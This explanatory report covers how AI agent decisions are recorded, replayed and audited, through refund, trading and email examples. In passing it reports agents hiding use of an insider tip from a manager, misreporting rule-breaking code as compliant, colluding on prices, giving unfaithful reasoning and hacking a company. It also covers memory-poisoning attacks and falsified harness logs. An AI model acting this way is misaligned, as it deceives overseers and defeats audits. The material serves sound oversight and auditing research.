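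Responsibility for an action often passes through several parties. The customer wrote to the support agent, which called the refund agent, which called the payment tool. If the log names only the refund agent and the payment tool, the auditor can see what made the payment but not who initiated it. For integrity, level 0 means that anybody with access could change an entry unnoticed, and level 3 means that digital signatures protect the record. The other four dimensions depend on integrity, since even a complete record is of little use if someone has rewritten it.

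The share of decidable rules counts every rule equally, so a shop that could check 19 minor rules but not REF-3 would score 95%. Nian and colleagues offer no method for deciding what score is good enough on any of the metrics, so an organisation has to set its own thresholds. They also concede that the metric for phases cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the software failed to record.

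A more basic problem is that several of the metrics can't be calculated from the record alone. The share of actions that appear in the record, for example, depends on the total number of actions, which an auditor who has only the record doesn't know. These metrics are therefore most useful before an agent goes into service. The shop could stage 50 refunds, have someone independently note every step, and compare those notes with the agent's log.

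The framework also covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "An operator must approve refunds above £200". It doesn't cover "The agent must not reveal anything that could identify the customer", because somebody has to judge what would identify a person. For rules like that, a good record includes the text the auditor needs to read, but software can't determine from it whether the agent complied.

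### How strong is the evidence?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results. First, they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects with a program that looks for security faults in source code. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

These security findings don't measure whether an auditor could reconstruct a decision. A payment tool that accepts unchecked input is dangerous but might still keep an excellent log. Nian and colleagues reply that systems which fail basic security checks are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but their scan does not test it. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings,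 and an automatic review classed 615 as probably false.

The program Aegis sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against the rules before the tool runs, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

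This is good evidence that an agent can keep detailed records without slowing down, but not that those records are sufficient for an audit. Aegis stores the tool's name, inputs and output, the time and the result of the rule check, but only part of the chain of responsibility. In the refund example, it would record the refund agent's payment but might not link it to the support agent's request. The 8.3 milliseconds also cover only the automatic steps, and an operator who has to approve a refund will take much longer.

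The third set of results concerns missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in the text each agent wrote, then used them to work out which agent had written which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with every agent's identifier removed, agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, though the comparison methods reached at most about 4%. This method may give an auditor a lead when no other record survives, but it cannot show whether an operator approved a refund.

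Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that they have not fully audited any working system. Their results are strong evidence that good records are practical to keep, but no one has yet tested whether the five dimensions lead auditors to correct findings.

### Three proposed formats

The formats proposed by Ojewale and colleagues, Tallam and Chernov overlap, but each leaves out something that the refund queries need:

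| What the auditor looks for | Ojewale and colleagues: audit trail | Tallam: evidence record | Chernov: decision artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A named actor | Every person and agent in the chain, with their permissions | The person who made the request, in a linked record |
| Rule applied | No separate field | The clauses behind the decision | The version of each policy checked |
| Approval | A separate event with owner, reasons and scope | Escalation to a person, as one possible decision | No separate field |
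| Inputs | A dataset identifier | The data touched | References to the context |
| Rejected options | No separate field | No separate field | Each option, with the reason for rejecting it |
| Outcome | The type of event, with details | A report from each system that carried out the decision | The identifier of the resulting plan |

Ojewale and colleagues designed their trail mainly to record how a model is trained, tested, deployed and later changed. The shop could use it to find out who approved version 3.2 of the refund agent, but could find out who approved refund R-1047 only if it added an event for every refund. An auditor may need both facts, because an operator can properly approve a refund proposed by a version that nobody had cleared for use.

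Tallam designed the evidence record to cover individual actions by agents. One component decides whether an action may go ahead, and four others carry out that decision by controlling the network, identities, devices and data. The record combines the decision with a report from each of the four. Its most useful part for the refund example is the list of permissions. If the support agent may refund up to £500 but gives the refund agent permission for only £350, an auditor could see that a payment of £410 exceeded the refund agent's limit.

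Tallam's records also contain identifiers that link each one to related records. If the shop's payment company refuses to hand over its record of R-1047, the auditor can still tell that a record is missing. Tallam used a thousand simulated workflows to test how much an auditor can infer from an incomplete set of records. The reconstruction never ruled out an action that had happened, and it never became less precise as more records arrived. A reconstruction that ruled out nothing would never rule out a real action either, so an auditor also needs to know how much the surviving records rule out.

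Chernov's decision artifact is the only one of the three with a field for the options that the software rejected. It has seven parts: the request, the policy versions, the context at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options with reasons, and an explanation of the choice. Chernov compared it with an ordinary admission log from Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers. A Kubernetes admission controller checks one proposed change at a time, accepts or rejects it, and logs the result.

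Chernov posed six questions an auditor might ask, and found that the decision artifact was enough to answer all six. The admission log was enough for two: whether the controller admitted the request, and why it rejected a proposal. The log did not show which option the software used, what else the software had considered, or whether an acceptable alternative was available. It also did not contain enough information to work out the decision again and check it.

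The same person designed the format and chose the questions, several of which concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives. None covers who approved the decision or which documents it relied on. An auditor using the four refund queries would get a different score, because the third would fail without an approval field, which the published layout lacks.

The prototype shows that whether a record seems sufficient depends on the questions chosen. In the decision Chernov examines in detail, it recorded three of the seven parts in full, three in part, and the context not at all, yet the record answered all six questions. Chernov also reproduced the choice from the artifact alone in ten out of ten cases, by picking the highest-ranked option recorded as passing the policies. This check would reveal a choice that contradicts its own record, but not a policy check that wrongly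 passed an option.

### Choosing fields before anyone asks

An organisation should design its records from its rules, because one missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. The shop could write a query for each rule, list the fields the query reads, and then run the queries on test records that include known violations. The test records for REF-3 should include a refund approved after payment, because a query that only looks for an operator's name would miss it.

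The form of a field matters as well as its presence. Chernov tried to express 49 published Kubernetes policies in a simple rule language that compares one field with one value, and managed only 3. Most real policies apply to every item in a list, such as every program in a deployment. Support for lists raised the total to 28. The other 21 needed features such as counting, adding up or more complex text matching. The shop's software also has to add up values to catch split refunds, such as two payments of £170 for one cracked screen. Adding up the payments for each order is easy if the order number has its own field, but difficult if it appears only in the agent's written explanation.

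Some of an auditor's questions will come from rules that nobody has written yet, so the shop cannot prepare for all of them. Storing everything would give the auditor too much to read and expose customers' private messages. Version numbers, times and identifiers are a sensible compromise. They take up little space, reveal less than the documents they point to, and let an auditor find those documents later if the shop has kept them. The shop should include them from the start, because a field added in November will be missing from the records of October's refunds.

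## How is a single past decision reconstructed?

The refund queries returned payments that looked wrong. To judge one, an auditor has to reconstruct the decision behind it, which means working out from records what information the system had, what it did and what it was allowed to do at the time.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, uses a fictional share purchase to show what reconstructing a decision involves. These agents read market news, decide what to buy and place the orders. In the example, an altered headline reports that an analyst has upgraded the chipmaker NVIDIA (ticker NVDA).

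| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The headline "NVDA upgraded" reaches the agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief "NVDA outlook positive" in its memory |
| 3 | The agent buys 2,000 NVIDIA shares |
| 4 | The agent makes an unrelated bond trade |
| 5 | The agent orders another 1,000 NVIDIA shares |
| 9 | A loss prompts the firm to start a review |

The agent's stated reason for buying was that the upgrade "signals upside", and its stated confidence was 90%. A reviewer who read only this would conclude that the agent had made a reasonable bet and been unlucky.

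### The Day 5 order, step by step

An auditor could reconstruct the second purchase in this order:

1. Fix the decision and its time. The auditor picks out the order for 1,000 shares and establishes when the agent decided to place it. The later steps all ask what was true at that moment.
2. Recover the inputs and the retrieved context. The agent had NVIDIA's share prices up to Day 5 and the belief it had stored on Day 1. An auditor who checked only that day's news would miss the headline.
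3. Identify the model version and settings. These include the prompt template and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's output.
4. Find the rule and the authorisation. The agent had a limit of 3,000 shares, which this order did not exceed even when added to the 2,000 already bought. The automatic check passed and the head of the trading desk approved the order.
5. Confirm the effect from outside. The broker's confirmation shows that it bought only 800 of the 1,000 shares. The agent's own books show 3,000 shares, but the firm owns 2,800.
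6. Replay the decision. The auditor runs the same version again on the recorded inputs. In the example, most replays produce the same order.

Replay comes last because it needs the inputs, version and settings from the earlier steps. The fifth step matters even when nobody doubts the trade order, because an agent that incorrectly recorded a holding of 3,000 shares might try to sell 200 that the firm did not have.

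Ren and colleagues rank evidence higher the less the agent controls it. From lowest to highest, they place the agent's own account, internal records, replays and other tests, inspection of the model's internals, and confirmation from outsiders such as a broker. In their full record of the Day 5 order, only the stated reason and confidence depend on the agent's own account.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because a rule can be in force without applying to the case, a distinction made in *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). For example, a purchasing rule may be the current version but cover only orders below a certain amount. An auditor therefore has to check the rule's scope as well as its version number.

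Some designs make it easier to show that an action was authorised. In *Authority-Inference Separation* by Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), which Ren and colleagues review, the agent can only propose a trade. Ordinary software checks the proposal and issues a single-use token for that exact trade, so each order has its permission attached. In tests, the design accepted none of the 36 unauthorised trades and all eight valid ones, while an agent given the rules only in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. The token does not record why the agent proposed the trade.

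### Back to the headline and forward to the orders

The reconstruction so far shows a properly approved order. To find out what went wrong, the reviewer works backwards from the loss to the purchases, then to the stored belief, and then to the headline. The reviewer then checks the original source's feed and finds that the source never carried the headline.

Next, the firm has to work forwards and find everything else that the false headline affected. The belief links to the orders on Days 3 and 5 but not to the bond trade on Day 4, which can stand. The firm also has to remove the belief from the agent's memory, or the agent may buy more shares on Day 10 for the same reason.

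Tracing forwards is necessary because losses don't reliably show which decisions were corrupted. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) in which the median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero. A firm that investigated only losing trades would have missed at least half of those attacks. They also review *TradeTrap* (2025), in which false memories persisted from one session to the next, so the damage may appear long after the cause.

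The result depends on what a link between records means. Ren and colleagues would mark each link as observed, declared or inferred. If software logs every memory entry it loads into the agent's prompt, the link is observed. If the agent lists the beliefs it relied on, the link is only declared. Even an observed link may not mean that the entry affected the decision. If an agent loads its entire memory before each decision, the log would link the belief to the bond trade as well, and the reviewer would have to rerun that trade without the belief to see whether the belief made any difference.

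### How much do existing studies record?

The main finding of the survey is that no reviewed study records all five elements that Ren and colleagues require for a reconstruction:

- time-stamped inputs
- the agent's reasoning
- the link from each order to the intent behind it
- the model version and configuration
- human intervention

The closest studies are Alpha Arena, a public contest in which AI models trade real money, and NextFund, a platform that tracks agents' portfolios. Both record inputs, reasoning and the link to intent, but not who approved a trade. With that evidence, a reviewer could see the Day 3 reasoning and the Day 5 order, but not the stored belief that connected them or the desk head's approval.

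One person assigned these scores, often from summaries rather than full papers, and Ren and colleagues call them provisional. In most of the studies, the researchers were also trying to build profitable agents or test the agents' forecasts, so they had little reason to record approvals. The finding is good evidence of a gap in research, but trading firms may keep better records than academics.

The five elements would not be enough for the NVIDIA case. They include the agent's reasoning, which the survey ranks as the weakest evidence, but omit records from outside the firm and changes to the agent's memory, both of which the survey lists separately. Without the memory changes, the reviewer could not connect Day 1 to Day 5, and nobody would notice the missing 200 shares without the outside records.

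### Why a replay can give a different answer

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not, for four main reasons.

The first source of variation is sampling. A model produces its output in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, which removes this source but not the others.

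Rounding is a less obvious cause. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Companies that host models process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text builds on that choice. An auditor cannot recreate the other customers' requests that shared the server on Day 5.

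The model may also have changed. In a survey cited by Ren and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that vendors update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running.

Finally, the vendor may have retired the model. An exact replay is then impossible unless the firm ran the model on its own computers and kept a copy. A newer model is a poor substitute, partly because it may have learned from its training data what happened next. In *HindsightBench* (2026), another study in the survey, all six of the 2026 models tested showed hindsight of this kind when given past economic data with the dates visible. A real trade replayed on a newer model could look foolish only because that model's training data included the later share prices.

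### How often do agents repeat themselves?

Ren and colleagues report that frontier models, the most capable ones, are 50 to 96% repeatable on identical inputs. The figures come from Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, whose March version covers more than 4,700 runs of seven models on three financial tasks with 50 invented cases each. The temperature was zero throughout. The table gives the share of cases in which a frontier model reached the same decision on every run:

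| Model | Transaction alerts | Faults in financial data | Portfolio trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | Excluded | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72% | 64% | 78% |

Both ends of the range come from the portfolio task, which Khatchadourian dropped from a later revision because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The other two tasks give a range of 64 to 94%. The revision also lists the model identifiers stored with each run, which show that the model called Claude Opus 4.5 in the March tables was Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The mistake could be corrected because the software had saved the exact identifier, which is a good reason for the third step of a reconstruction.

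These percentages are hard to compare because some cases had three runs and others had eight. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. The models were also old by late 2026, and the tools were simulated. The study is strong evidence that a temperature of zero does not guarantee a repeatable decision, but it can't be used to determine how often a particular company's agent would repeat its decisions today.

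Pang and colleagues found similar variation in a smaller test with five calls per case. DeepSeek's exact-repeat rate was 70% on a set of 20 cases and 87% on a set of 100, while Kimi's was 96% on the larger set.

### What a matching replay establishes

A matching replay shows that the recorded version and inputs can produce the recorded decision. How strongly this supports the record depends on how easily the agent would have reached the same decision on other inputs. In Khatchadourian's tests, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer on every run for all 50 transaction alerts. It answered "investigate" for 76% of the alerts and was right about only 38%. If somebody had replaced the recorded inputs of one "investigate" decision with those of another alert, the replay would probably still have matched.

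A match also does not show that the decision was proper. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time. It may also reach the same decision through different checks. In the two tasks that remain in the revised study, the frontier models made the same sequence of tool calls on every run in only 20 to 70% of cases. If a rule requires the agent to check a sanctions list before clearing a payment, the auditor must look at the original run, because a replay may include a check that the original skipped.

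A single mismatch between a replay and the original decision could be due to chance, a changed version or a changed input, so the auditor should replay the decision many times. If the original order appears in 14 of 20 replays, it was normal behaviour for this agent under the recorded conditions. If it appears in none of the 20, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 14% (the 95% upper limit), and the auditor has good reason to check whether the recorded version or inputs are wrong.

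Khatchadourian argued in the March version that a regulator who picks several past decisions for replay will expect all of them to match. An agent that repeats each decision with a probability of 90% would match on all of ten decisions only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A firm could meet this standard by choosing a rigid model that is usually wrong, which would serve its customers badly. Courts also review officials' decisions without being able to replay them. Replay is better treated as one more test of the record than as a condition for passing an audit.

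### Why the agent's reasons are a claim to test

The agent's explanation is usually the most detailed and readable account available, but the model generated it, and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that produced the decision. Training can make explanations less accurate. For example, when developers reward a model for profitable trades, they also reinforce the reasoning text that came with those trades, whether or not it was accurate.

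Ren and colleagues bring together several experiments on this point. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it an illegal insider tip. In most runs the model used the tip, and it usually concealed this in its report to its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it. More recent work has found less dramatic mismatches. AlMarri and colleagues (2025) asked models which inputs had mattered in financial classification tasks, and the answers did not match the inputs that had driven the results. In a September 2026 study of pricing agents by Lee and Park, the model that colluded most stated its cooperative intent openly, but its reasoning was unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price.

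These results mean that an auditor can't tell a true explanation from a false one by reading it, not that most explanations are false. Stated confidence needs checking too. In the fictional case, only 60% of the agent's earlier calls at "90% confidence" had been right.

An explanation is still a useful lead. The agent mentioned an upgrade, so the auditor can replay the Day 5 decision with and without the upgrade headline to see whether it mattered. If the agent buys in 18 of 20 replays with the headline and in 3 of 20 without it, the 95% intervals are about 70 to 97% and 5 to 36%, so the headline clearly made a difference.

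Deleting the headline would probably change nothing if "NVDA outlook positive" stayed in the agent's memory, so the auditor has to remove that belief too. By Day 5 the agent also owned 2,000 shares that it had bought because of the headline. Removing the belief but keeping those shares tests whether the belief affected the second order. To find out what the agent would have done without ever seeing the headline, the auditor must restart from Day 1.

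### Comparing decision paths

Two runs of an AI agent can end in the same decision but differ in ways that matter to an auditor. Pang and colleagues describe two purchase requests that an agent recommends approving. In one, the agent reads a current warning about the supplier, applies the right policy, confirms the budget and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the warning is out of date, the budget check times out and somebody pushes the request through informally.

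DNative-Twin is a system for finding differences between a past decision and its replay. It stores each decision as a graph that links the evidence, tool calls, rules and approvals to the final action. It then replays the decision in an isolated copy that cannot place real orders, and lists where the two paths diverge. A set of rules classifies each difference as benign, material, critical or unresolved. Fetching two documents in a different order, for example, is benign. A difference is material if it changes evidence or approvals that matter, critical if it breaches a mandatory requirement, and unresolved if there is insufficient evidence.

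The replay needs something to stand in for the tools, and the choice changes what the auditor learns:

| How the tool responds during replay | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| It returns the response recorded at the time | Whether the agent decides the same way on what it saw then |
| A read-only copy runs again | How the agent would act on the current data |
| A substitute returns a chosen result, such as a timeout | How the agent would handle that situation |

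An auditor of a past decision normally wants the first option. With the second, a replay of the NVIDIA order might use December's share price for a decision made in October.

Pang and colleagues' most informative result was that the system, when it compared only the graphs, wrongly classed all 40 cases with an unrecorded tool timeout as benign. A later experiment included 90 differences that the system should have left unresolved. It identified none of them from the graph alone. Adding the recorded state of the tools raised the number to 60, and adding the results of separate verification checks raised it to 90. The researchers had inserted the verification results themselves, so the perfect score shows the value of having that information, not how often a company would have it. The test also contained no critical cases.

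The event logs came from real business processes, but the researchers had to add the AI prompts and the grants of authority. A company that wants to compare paths this way would therefore probably have to record more than its existing systems do.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Comparing paths shows where two runs differ. When a run fails, the auditor looks for the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the NVIDIA case, that step arguably came on Day 1, when the agent stored the belief without checking the headline, although the loss appeared eight days later.

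Automated methods have been poor at finding the step that caused a failure. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Ren and colleagues still cited these figures in November 2026, though stronger models may since have improved on them. They also cite *TelemetrySuffBench* by Zhu and Pu (2026), which found that the data agents commonly log is much better for detecting a failure than for locating where it began. A better model can't fully make up for necessary detail missing from the log.

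One promising approach is to change a suspected step and rerun the steps that follow, as with the headline test. As in that test, chance can affect the result. If an agent fails half the time on a task, one successful rerun after a correction is weak evidence that the correction was responsible. When software flags a suspected step, an auditor should treat it as a place to start reading.

### An AI assistant for the auditor

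Trading agents can make more decisions than people have time to reconstruct. Ren and colleagues therefore propose an "audit sub-agent", a language model that helps review other agents. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare the agent's books with the broker's. The sub-agent would choose cases for review, assemble timelines and draft findings, citing the records that support each one. A human auditor or regulator would check those records and sign off on the findings.

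The sub-agent would have read-only access. Its model would come from a different family than the trading agent's, because two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. In the NVIDIA case, it could draft the finding that two orders relied on a headline absent from the source's feed, with a link to each record. To guard against automation bias, the human should open the links instead of just approving the summary.

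Nobody has tested the proposal, and *ReguSim* (2026), a study included in the survey, gives some reason for caution. It used language models to monitor simulated traders, and the monitors relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. Removing the names cut their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler detector did better. Ren and colleagues suggest inserting known faults into a simulated trading history and counting how many of the affected decisions the sub-agent finds. A firm should run this test before relying on the sub-agent, and should also count the sound decisions that it wrongly flags.

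### Recovered data in the Tesla trial

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, lawyers had to reconstruct what both a machine and its driver did. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The driver, George McGee, was bending down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

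The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it lacked key data from the crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. The recovered data showed that the car had sent Tesla a copy shortly after the collision. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The plaintiffs could recover it only because the damaged computer still existed. A customer of a hosted AI agent usually has no such device to examine.

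Even with a detailed reconstruction, the jury still had to decide how to divide blame between the driver and Tesla. On 1 August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). This was the first US verdict to hold the company liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the defence-side law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*.

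The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is the July brief.

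## What can an auditor prove from the records?

In the NVIDIA example, only the broker's confirmation showed that the firm owned 200 fewer shares than its agent had recorded. Many agents do work that no outside party can confirm, so the auditor's main evidence is the log written by the harness that ran the agent. The auditor therefore has to establish who wrote each record and who could have changed it.

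An agent's own summary of its work is even weaker evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that 22% of agents' reports in a laboratory test described rule-breaking code as compliant.

A harness can also produce a misleading record by leaving things out, even if every entry is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, as its developers had released it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and left both the reply and the refusal out of the saved record. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, though each record looked complete and orderly. The researchers found the gaps only because they had kept their own copy of what passed between the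 harness and the model. Such gaps can matter to an auditor. For example, a refund agent's blocked attempt may be the only sign that it later split a payment in two.

Dai and colleagues then had an AI model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. It found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the framework itself wrote. The model had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, where the first model had given none. No person rechecked these verdicts. The sample consists mainly of open-source coding agents and excludes products such as Claude Code, whose source is not public, so other systems, such as a bank's in-house payment agent, may keep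 better records.

### Hash chains and signatures

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If somebody changes entry 2 from "pay £340" to "pay £140", the entry no longer matches h₂. If they replace h₂ with a new fingerprint, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Somebody who controls the whole log can still recalculate every later fingerprint and produce a chain that looks valid. The organisation can guard against this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider, because a rewritten chain will not contain the fingerprint that the outsider holds.

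The writer of an entry can sign it with a secret key, and anybody can check this digital signature with the matching public key. If nobody has stolen the secret key, a valid signature shows the auditor which program or person signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since.

Both methods protect the record's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not its completeness, meaning that the harness recorded every relevant event. If the harness never recorded a £340 payment, the chain links the entry before the payment to the entry after it. Numbering the entries does not reveal the omission, because an unrecorded event never received a number. A signature also does not make an entry true, because a program can sign a false statement.

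Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a harness called aider and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model hadn't written, reporting that all the tests had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, which was the correct result because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

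### What readers notice

A careful reader might spot what a hash chain misses. That reader is increasingly likely to be an AI model, because agents leave more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the research group METR into agents that had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse this evidence.

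The Hearsay benchmark measures how much a reader can learn from an agent's record. Five harnesses each ran 14 short coding tasks twice, producing 140 runs. Three AI models and a panel of volunteers read records of these runs and tried to name the fault the agent had been working on. They also judged whether somebody had altered the record. To test this, the researchers copied 115 records and carefully removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy.

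| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped, because models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But Claude, the best reader, noticed only half of the alterations. Gemini noticed 85%, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. If one record in ten were altered, about half of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five of Gemini's.

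The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label each quotation as corroborated or not, where "corroborated" meant resting on something other than the agent's own words. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations corroborated, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found that 69% were. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. An auditor who asks a model how well supported its findings are should therefore expect an overestimate.

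Missing entries were the hardest to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether each of aider's records was a faithful account of the run. Neither model could tell the records with a missing reply from the faithful ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Of the 14 records with the invented paragraph, DeepSeek called 11 unfaithful, the same number as for the faithful records, while Claude flagged all 14. Yet when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's report every time.

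Stronger models have since appeared and may be better at spotting inventions, which can contradict the rest of a record, but a clean omission may leave no contradiction to find. Having another agent of the same kind read the record also doesn't help much. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by how independent they are, using the example of an agent that checks purchase invoices. It gives the lowest grade both to an agent that certifies its own work and to an internal audit team that rechecks the invoices with a second agent built on the same family of models and the same data connections.

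### Comparing two accounts of the same run

A second writer is a component outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of what they do. Dai and colleagues placed one at the two points a harness cannot avoid, where it recorded every message between the harness and the model, and every program started or file changed on the computer. They call this record a ledger.

Software then compares the two accounts. If a message appears only in the ledger, the harness left it out of its record. If a message appears only in the harness's record, the harness invented or changed it. The comparison needs a few exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as a note that the run has ended.

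| Records tested | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's deliberately false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The DeepSeek result overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the software would have wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The first GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing, because the researchers had published every rule to their repository before the runs began. Its result of 64 out of 66 has a 95% interval of about 90% to 99%. The software also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent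 had in fact dropped those calls.

The 97% and 49% figures are not directly comparable because the checks and the readers were tested on different records. The checks found 98 of the 115 altered records that the readers had seen, but they had the advantage of comparing them with the originals. The gap is still too large for that advantage alone to explain.

The AI readers named the fault in the original runs about as often with the ledger as without it. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations. For now, ordinary software is better for comparing the two accounts, and an auditor or an AI reader can then investigate the mismatches.

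All of this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. The method should work on other tasks wherever something outside the harness also records the actions, but nobody has measured how well it would work on, say, a month of refunds.

### What a claim has to specify

Better records do not help if nobody has decided what they are supposed to prove. A company might state that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. It isn't clear from this which emails count, what approval means or where an auditor should look. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anybody examines the evidence:

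- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

For the email claim, Zhao invents a firm whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them. The firm's policy P-7, version 3, covers emails that carry attachments outside the firm. Each must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorisation server separate from the agent. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

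The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met this policy. The three relevant records are the log the agent itself writes, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. All external email has to pass through the gateway.

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each email met the policy. It is contradicted if the records show even one violation. When the violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In every other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

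The rewritten claim is narrower than the company's original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A buyer who reads the original in a brochure might expect more than the auditor has agreed to check.

### The email claim in five states of evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor can report that the agent has wider access than it needs, because its task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor cannot prove or disprove the claim about March.

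In State B, the auditor also has the logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's log refers to a grant. The server's log shows that a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and independently calculated a matching hash. This email met the policy, but the claim as a whole lacks support until the auditor has matched every other email from March.

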